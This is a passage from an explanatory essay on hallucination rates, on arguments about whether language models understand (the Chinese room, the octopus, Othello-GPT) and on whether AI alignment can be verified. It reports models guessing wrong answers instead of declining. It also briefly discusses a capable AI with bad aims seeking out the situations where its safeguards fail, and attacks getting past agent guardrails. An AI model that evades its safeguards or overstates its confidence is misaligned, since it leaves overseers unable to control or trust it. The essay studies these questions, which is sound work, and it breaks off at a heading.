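Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered every model's score because it reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's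 score at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 even with the rule stated, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages a useful remedy. It doesn't show how much hallucination would remain if benchmarks changed. The negative scores suggest that models' confidence also doesn't match their accuracy well.

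### A trade-off inside the model

The title of Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, suggests a much stronger result than the current version contains. Karpowicz treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. The main theorem concerns questions on which these parts compete over a fact that they all hold. For such questions, no way of combining their reports can do all of the following:

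- report what the parts know truthfully;
- avoid adding confidence that their knowledge does not support;
- keep every relevant part involved;
- give the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz writes that the result is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". The trade-off in the auction disappears when the parts of the model do not compete. A related result for transformers does not require the parts to disagree, but the excess confidence it shows depends on how the model is divided into parts. The paper also uses "hallucination" to mean unsupported confidence, so a true answer can count as a hallucination.

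In one of Karpowicz's examples, a user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model's only information is that the talks took place and what one side wanted. The model could answer with those two facts and add that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a sacrifice because users may find it unsatisfying. Most people would call it the right answer, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

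### What each result rules out

The table sets out the goals that these arguments concern.

| Goal | Can a model achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Match every possible truth function on every input | No, by the diagonal argument |
| Answer every question and never be wrong | No, because some answers are not available to anyone |
| Match the frequencies of real text and state no falsehoods | No, if many arbitrary facts appear only once |
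| State no falsehoods, but decline some questions | Yes, as the database program does |
| Be wrong only rarely in use | Yes in principle, with enough good data |

In Dardashti's terms, the third row is a no-go result that shows how to avoid its own conclusion. Developers can give up calibration to the training text, which few users would miss. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short summary of the 2025 paper, gives the second row as the reason for expecting that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent. It also denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when unsure. The usefulness of such a model would depend on how often it has to abstain.

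### Rates in 2026 and the cost of declining

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, that measures both what models can recall and whether they decline when they don't know. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a model loses no points for declining. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it can be high even for a model that is seldom wrong.

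Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test. It answers 79 per cent of questions correctly and scores 67, so it gets about 12 per cent wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 per cent, meaning that it guesses more often than not when it doesn't know an answer. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest, at 8 per cent, so a model doesn't need to know a great deal to have a low rate.

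Newer models do not always decline more questions than older ones. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 per cent of questions correctly, up from 65.4 per cent for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22 to 23.8 per cent of all questions, about as much as correct answers did. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1, which declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

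Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how serious an error is. A more cautious model might get only half the questions right but have a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, answering 2 per cent of questions wrongly and leaving 48 per cent unanswered. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it scores 48, well below Fable 5.2's 67. If an error loses nine points, the cautious model scores 32, and Fable 5.2 would score −29 unless it declined more often.

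## The claim that systems trained on text cannot understand

Some philosophers and linguists think that a model could answer every question correctly and still understand nothing it wrote. People often confuse two claims about systems trained only on text. The behavioural claim is that such a system will fail when it meets situations unlike those in its data. The constitutive claim is that, because of what understanding consists in, the system would lack it however well it performed. A test can refute only the behavioural claim, because the constitutive claim allows that the system might pass.

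### The Chinese room

The best-known constitutive argument comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). At the time, Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A program could answer that he did not eat it, although this was not in the story. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood what they read.

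Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the reasoning in three steps, roughly as follows:

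1. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Running the program is therefore not enough.

Searle's argument allows for thinking machines. He said that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial object with the same causal powers would think too. He denied only that something could understand solely because it runs a certain program. He pointed out that a computer simulation of lactation produces no milk, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of thought to produce thought.

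But simulation sometimes produces the real thing. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing the game, and the person's moves would still be real chess moves. The comparison with lactation doesn't settle the dispute over whether understanding is more like milk, which a simulation can't produce, or more like chess moves, which it can.

### The systems and robot replies

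According to the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, notes and stored symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, Searle argued, and still not understand Chinese.

Several philosophers think this answer fails because one head could hold two minds. David Cole imagines asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them proves little. Searle replied that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and his argument had already questioned whether good answers are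 sufficient evidence.

In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of a man's brain, however big the program. Daniel Dennett replied that nobody had said they did, since the claim was about the system and not the man. Dennett also complained that Searle's argument concerned an imaginary program vastly grander than any that existed. The room is hard to picture at the scale of a real language model. GPT-3 performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes, and a person doing one operation a second without sleep would need about 11,000 years per token. Intuitions about a man leafing through a rule book may not apply to a system of that size.

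According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but one with cameras and limbs could learn what a hamburger is, as a child does. Searle replied that this concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that other kinds might work.

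The thought experiment makes it plausible that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't show that nothing else in the room does, which step 3 requires. The systems reply is also incomplete, because it gives no independent reason to think that the system understands.

### The octopus

Forty years later, two computational linguists made a similar argument about language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation

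M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i). Each pair joins an expression e to a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker can use e to get across. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent from it. A language model, in their sense, trains only on predicting strings of text. It sees many examples of e and none of i, so they conclude that it has no way to learn M.

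In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that when A described things made of ropes and nails. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. O cannot connect her words to actual sticks and bears, so it cannot give useful advice.

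Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, a claim about behaviour that Searle never made. They also deny that O understands the catapult message, even when A is happy with the reply. Guerzhoy similarly separates their claim about what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data from their claim that calling the result understanding is a category error.

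### How the predictions turned out

Bender and Koller tried two of their examples on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five in four attempts and gave no number in another. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". For the other example, GPT-2 produced stories about a bear in which a survivalist advised punching the bear and running to the store, or placing sticks over one's head.

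Bender and Koller's arithmetic prediction was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020, because OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3 in May. GPT-3 was also trained only to predict text, and with worked examples in the prompt it got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memory of those exact sums cannot explain the score. GPT-3 still did badly on five-digit additions. Bender and Koller had argued that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say, but a learner that finds even an imperfect rule doesn't have to memorise every case.

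Nobody seems to have repeated the bear test systematically on later models. It would be a weak test now, because Bender and Koller's paper, which includes the example, is online, and people have written a lot about bear attacks. A fairer version would use an emergency that nobody has described, with an odd set of materials.

Their paper also includes two thought experiments that are more tightly controlled. In one, a model trains on Java programs without ever seeing their inputs or outputs, and then has to predict what a new program will output. They called this "patently unfair" to make the point that the training data leave out what the test requires. In 2024 GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of short Python programs 81 per cent of the time on a test called CRUXEval. This doesn't refute them directly, because public code and its documentation contain many examples of inputs with their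 outputs. But Bender and Koller accept that such examples provide partial grounding, meaning a link between form and something outside it, which implies that ordinary text contains some of what they said it lacks.

In the other experiment, a model trains on English text and photographs without being told which words go with which pictures, and must then answer questions about a photograph. In 2025 Dominik Schnaus and colleagues showed that part of this is feasible. They compared the patterns of similarity inside a network trained on images with those inside another trained on text. If both networks represent cats as more like dogs than lorries, that helps identify which cluster of pictures goes with which word. For small sets of categories, they could match pictures to words better than chance without any labelled examples. This is much simpler than answering questions about a scene, but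 it shows that unpaired text and images contain some information about how they correspond.

Bender and Koller discuss a possible counterexample to their argument. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated pairs. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be right, but anyone who explains every success this way has given up the behavioural claim and is defending only the constitutive one.

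### Simplicity and the unseen world

Guerzhoy replied to the octopus argument in a short 2024 paper, *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Suppose O has read thousands of messages in which coconuts fall, float, roll downhill and break on rocks but not on sand. O could store all these messages, or it could assume that a coconut is a hard, round object lighter than water. That assumption explains all the messages and predicts what A will say when a coconut lands in the sea. A learner with an inductive bias towards simple explanations would therefore choose it.

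Physicists have learned about many things they could not touch. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune after others had calculated its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Guerzhoy takes the history of physics as evidence that a learner with suitable biases could learn to predict physical processes. Whether such learning works depends on what our universe is like, so nobody can rule it out by definition.

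This reply has limits, because the simplest explanation of some messages may be wrong, and several possible worlds may fit them equally well. From messages alone, O could learn that left and right are opposites and that most people write with the right hand, but not which side of its own body is the left. To learn that, O would need at least one point of contact with the world that A and B share. O could still give good advice about many things without it, including which hand A should use to throw a stick.

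### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that a word gets its meaning mainly from the objects it refers to. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't, because such a machine is impossible. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" at once, although none exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on a particular sort of object, since a stamp could be a barcode, a sheet of glass or an electronic tag inside the envelope. Something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

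Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. In physics, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them, and people can reason with it although few could say what mass ultimately is. Text contains much information about such relations because the people who wrote it had the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

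They also cite research on colour. A model trained only on text had learned much of how colours relate to one another, such as which ones are similar. In other work, models needed only a few examples to link their colour words to actual colours, which suggests that they had already learned most of the structure. Similarly, if someone showed O a coconut, a rope and a nail, it might quickly work out many of the other words.

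Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. They don't claim that models understand language just as people do, and they note that models trained on images as well as text match human judgements better. O lacks the part of "coconut" that concerns what coconuts look like, much as people once lacked the part of "water" that concerns hydrogen and oxygen, though the word still had meaning for them.

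One objection is that even theories of this kind require more than relations between words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that inferentialism, which explains meaning by the inferences people draw, also requires some interaction with the world. Seeing a cat entitles someone to say "That is a cat", and hearing the sentence may lead someone to act, but a text-only model has neither connection to the world.

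Another reply is that speakers can borrow reference from their community. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this argument to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Most people who talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano never met him, but they still refer to him because their use of the name descends from that of people who did. A model trained on a community's text might inherit its references in the same way. The argument depends on whether a model counts as using the words or only as reproducing them, which is close to the original question.

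### A board inside a network

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that one can tell what a model means only by looking at its internal states, not from its design or training data. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with the board game Othello, a world small enough to check completely. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line.

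Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 followed by D6, and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

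They then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong on an untrained copy. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats these edits as confirmation that the internal board helps cause the model's choice of moves.

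Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, had done poorly at telling black discs from white in the model's activity. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when they were trained to tell "mine" from "yours" instead, because the model represents the board from the viewpoint of whoever moves next. Adding a single direction to the activity was then enough to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board. The table gives the average number of wrong moves in the model's list of legal moves, judged against the altered board.

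| Change to the model's activity | Errors per position |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Li and colleagues' editing method | 0.12 |
| Adding one direction | 0.10 |

The internal board explains only part of what the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it works out the full board. It may be using shortcuts, since any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. In 2024 another group of researchers argued that the model computes the board with many local rules instead of one general procedure. A model can thus represent its world accurately without learning the simple rules that generate it.

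The result also holds for other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board completely, whereas text describes the world partially and sometimes falsely.

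### Inside larger models, and where they fail

Researchers have since found similar structures in models that handle ordinary language. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that internal features representing Texas, which the prompt did not mention, led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was using the fact that Dallas is in Texas, as a person might, rather than just a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

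Other studies have found models that predict well without an accurate picture of what they are predicting. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for New York taxi journeys. The models gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers included roads that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 67 per cent. In 2025 Vafa and another group trained a transformer on planetary orbits, which it predicted accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one set of solar systems to another.

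Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found a related weakness in commercial models in 2025. The models correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme. Examiners can test students with a few questions because a student who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it. A correct definition from a model is weaker evidence that it can apply the concept.

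These findings are the best current support for the behavioural claim. They show that good predictions don't guarantee a sound model of the world, and that a system can fail where a person with the same test scores would not. But they don't support Bender and Koller's conclusion that learning from form can never provide such a model. The taxi and orbit networks were small and trained on a single kind of data, and Othello-GPT succeeded on the same sort of training task.

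### Images, feedback and action

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They wrote that a model could conceivably learn meaning from data that connect language to something else, to the extent that those data represent what people intend. Their examples were photographs, signs of whether a conversation succeeded, and tests that come with computer code.

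Developers now train leading models on more than text. Many models learn from images paired with text. People rate how well answers serve a request, and their ratings are evidence of what the request meant. In reinforcement learning for programming, a model writes code, a computer runs it, and the result affects the next round of training. Bender and Koller's Java example leaves out this information. Agents also act on websites and files and observe what happens. The octopus argument assumes training on text alone, so it does not apply to these systems, although one can still ask how much each kind of data adds.

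The Chinese room argument still applies. Searle's response to the robot reply covers cameras and motors, and he would probably have said the same of ratings and test results, since all reach the computer as more symbols.

### What could count as evidence of understanding

The constitutive claim is hard to test because people mean different things by "understanding". If it means having concepts with the right relations to each other, experiments like those on Othello-GPT and Claude are direct evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the linguist and computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who argues that studies of models' internal representations, rather than thought experiments, should settle the matter. If understanding requires the right causal links to objects, we can examine how a system was trained and what it is connected to. A text-only model may fail this standard where a robot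 passes.

Searle thought that understanding depends on causal powers of the brain, as photosynthesis depends on certain chemistry, and that whether other materials could have those powers is an empirical question. If neuroscientists identified the powers, engineers could check whether a chip has them. Nobody has identified them yet, so the claim that computers lack them is no better supported than the opposite claim.

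Some defenders of the room think it lacks conscious experience. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts that symbols need sensory and motor connections to the world, but argues that even a robot with these would lack the feeling of understanding. There is no agreed test for such a feeling in a machine, and Harnad is right that fluent answers are not one. People formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turned their own statements into questions. Bender, who still defends the sceptical view, argues in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, that readers supply the meaning in a chatbot's text and so overestimate what produced it.

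*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Anyone who ties understanding to consciousness faces the difficulty that we judge other people by their behaviour too. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to other people, not how we know that they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further problem that natural selection could not have favoured creatures that truly understood their companions over creatures that only seemed to, if both behaved in exactly the same way. Searle's defenders can answer that evolution acted only on biological materials, and that in brains the behaviour and the experience may come from the same process. If so, human behaviour is good evidence of human understanding, but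 the same behaviour in a computer may not be good evidence that the computer understands.

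## The claim that alignment cannot be verified

An AI system is aligned if it has the aims and behavior its developers or users intend. The claim that nobody can verify this has at least three meanings. It may mean that no algorithm can check every possible program, that nobody can be certain about the models now in use, or that people will never have adequate grounds to trust an advanced system. Mathematicians have proved the first, and there is strong evidence for the second. Nobody has shown that the third is true.

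### Why no algorithm can check every program

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program that has not stopped after a year may still stop tomorrow. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

The reasoning is the same as in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem. For any algorithm meant to solve the problem, somebody can write a program that does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts it will do.

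In Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, this becomes a result about safety. They imagine a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Do something harmful.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops. A checker that could always tell whether HaltHarm is harmful could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. For example, T might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm is then harmless only because the hypothesis is true, and nobody could have proved it harmless before November 2026.

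In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem applies to any definition of alignment in terms of behaviour, unless the definition counts every program as aligned or none.

### What the theorem leaves open

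Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, is impossible. By containment they mean an algorithm that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. Their proof depends on both requirements. An algorithm can prevent all harm by blocking every program, or by allowing a program only after proving it harmless. The theorem implies only that the second kind of algorithm will also block some harmless programs.

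*Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies a result about all programs to one superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

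That last suggestion has become harder to carry out, because AI agents now routinely write and run code. But their developers can limit how long each program runs, which removes the undecidability. Anyone can check whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. The code might still do harm within that time, but the halting problem no longer prevents anyone from finding out whether it does.

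Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of internal states. They noted that every attempt to prove that about 40 five-state machines run forever had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each five-state machine stops and published a computer-checked proof. People solved the five-state case even though the general problem is undecidable.

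The paper is also more cautious than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible and that the best of them would have a small error rate. They point out that people use smartphones without proof that the phones are safe. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't be used to answer that question.

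### Programs designed to be checked

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the AI is an arbitrary program. It proposes that developers start with components already proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an unlimited number of systems that have the property by construction.

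Melo and colleagues also want AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, and so does a chatbot with a cap on the length of its answers. An agent that calls a model repeatedly until a job is finished may never halt. They suggest adding a counter that forces such an agent into a final state after a certain number of steps.

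Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to decide whether it is harmless. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps, and do something harmful only if T has stopped by then. This program halts for every n, but deciding whether it is harmless for all n would again solve the halting problem. So the input length must be limited too, as Melo and colleagues assume in their main example. There are 2ᴸ inputs of L bits, so a checker could in principle try them all.

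Undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. Without new input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could in principle run the machine and watch for a repeated state, but this is impractical even for small memories. One kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Language models pose a similar problem, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

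Exhaustive checking is therefore hopeless, but a proof doesn't need to check each case. For example, mathematicians can prove that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers without trying every pair.

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that would work with any model that halts. A second program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system provably never produces an output that the judge rejects. The whole difficulty then lies in writing the judge, as they acknowledge. A judge that looks at one output at a time might approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole.

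### Hidden assumptions

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect more than 40 results and conjectures and mark which have proofs. They warn that some of the theorems are too specific or have "implicit assumptions that limit application".

One example is Roman Yampolskiy's earlier argument that people cannot control advanced AI. It uses self-defeating orders such as "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey. The survey notes that the proof works only under degenerate conditions and would also show that people cannot control themselves. The proof rules out a machine that carries out every possible order to the letter, but no user needs such a machine.

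Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI system to be 100 per cent safe, for two reasons. The first is the limits of deduction, such as Rice's theorem, but those limits apply to methods meant to work for every program and don't rule out a proof about a particular program. The second, better reason is that a proof about an AI's effects has to start from a description of the world, and we don't know the world's axioms. If the description is wrong, the system can still do harm even if the proof is valid. They consider probabilistic guarantees attainable.

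### The Alignment Trap

Yao argues in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) that making AI safe through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a complex task. But Yao argues that teaching a system every safety rule would require examples that cover each rule in every context, and that developers could produce those examples only if they already knew all the rules.

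This overlooks learners' ability to generalise. Children learn to speak grammatically from a small sample of the possible sentences, without anyone listing the rules. As with Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean learning must fail.

Yao supports the argument with several theorems, including one on how much computation checking requires. Suppose a system reads m bits and uses them as the values of the m true-or-false variables in a logical formula. It acts safely if the formula is true and unsafely otherwise, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding this is coNP-complete, so no fast method works for every formula if the usual conjectures about hard problems are right.

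That much is correct. But Yao says checking is also intractable at a tolerance of one failure in a billion, which the paper says society would demand of powerful systems. The proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, the failure rate of a system with a single bad input. The table applies this limit to a tolerance of one in a billion.

| Input bits (m) | Possible inputs | Does the proof cover a tolerance of one in a billion? |
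|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | Yes, but a computer can try every input |
| 29 | about 537 million | Yes, but a computer can try every input |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | No |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | No |

The theorem therefore applies to this tolerance only where checking every input is feasible. Larger systems may be intractable to verify for other reasons, but this proof does not show that they are.

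In another theorem, Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume among all possible settings, and that training will therefore almost never find one. Yao defines a safety margin, counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε, and notes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. If a network's margin is strictly greater than ε, any small enough change to its weights keeps the margin above ε, so the safe settings around that network have positive volume. Yao claims in the proof that an arbitrarily small step can always take the margin below ε, but this is true only of a network whose margin is exactly ε.

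Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 0.372 per cent of them, or about 186, met the safety threshold. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if the set of safe policies had zero volume, a random sample would almost never include one.

Yao's stronger reply to the objection that worst cases are rare is that a capable system with bad aims would look for the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail, so their rarity offers little protection. This is a good reason not to rely on average failure rates for such a system. It doesn't show that every capable system will have bad aims, or that nobody could find out whether one does.

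### Guardrails and unprovable truths

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks whether a chatbot's guardrails could ever block every forbidden prompt. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the string x is longer than n". For any n, this is true of all but finitely many strings, but if n is large enough, no reliable checker can confirm a proof of it for even one string.

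To see why, imagine a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one for some string x, and then prints x. The program consists of fixed code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. This short program would then print a string that, according to the proof, no short program can print.

The theorem does not support Vassilev's inference that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. The proof takes this prompt from those the policy already blocks. A filter that blocks every prompt meets the theorem's conditions and lets no prompts through.

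Guardrails do fail in practice. Vassilev cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. These tests are better evidence of weakness than the theorem, though only for the systems tested. Vassilev recommends continuing to search for prompts that get through and updating the policy when one is found, which makes sense whether or not the theorem applies.

### What people can prove about neural networks

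Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

A neural network is harder to verify than a conventional program because its behaviour depends on a huge number of weights instead of readable instructions. A common method is to take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every output. If everything in the output range is acceptable, the calculation is a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

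But the calculated range can be much too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two units each output x. Their difference is always 0. A verifier that treats the units separately uses only the fact that each output lies between 0 and 1, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Such overestimates tend to grow with each layer. Splitting the input ranges into smaller pieces helps, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

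In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, each with 300 hidden units. For example, they proved that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they mostly prove that small changes to a given picture will not change its label. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

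These networks are far smaller than a leading language model, and nobody has proved that one of those is honest or harmless on every prompt. Writing proofs may become less of an obstacle, since AI systems can now produce them on the scale of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But somebody still has to state what the proof should establish.

### Stating what "aligned" means

A verifier can check that a picture's label stays the same because that property is easy to write down. Alignment is harder to write down. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that people mostly understand it intuitively and that it needs a more rigorous definition.

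Even "never help to poison anyone" is hard to define for a system that outputs text. The same paragraph about a chemical may help a doctor treat a patient or help a murderer, so the definition has to include who reads the text and what happens next. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI, which would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. Its guarantees could be no more reliable than its model of the world.

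Developers also cannot derive a definition just by observing what people do. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, even if the observer favours simple explanations. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. To tell which, an observer needs assumptions about how people plan.

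Properties narrower than alignment are easier to state. For example, engineers could prove that the software around an agent never releases a payment without a valid approval code from a person. The proof would be about the payment software, so it would hold whatever the model did, provided the model could not obtain the code. It would fall far short of showing that the model is aligned, but it would rule out one kind of harm.

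### What a clean test record shows

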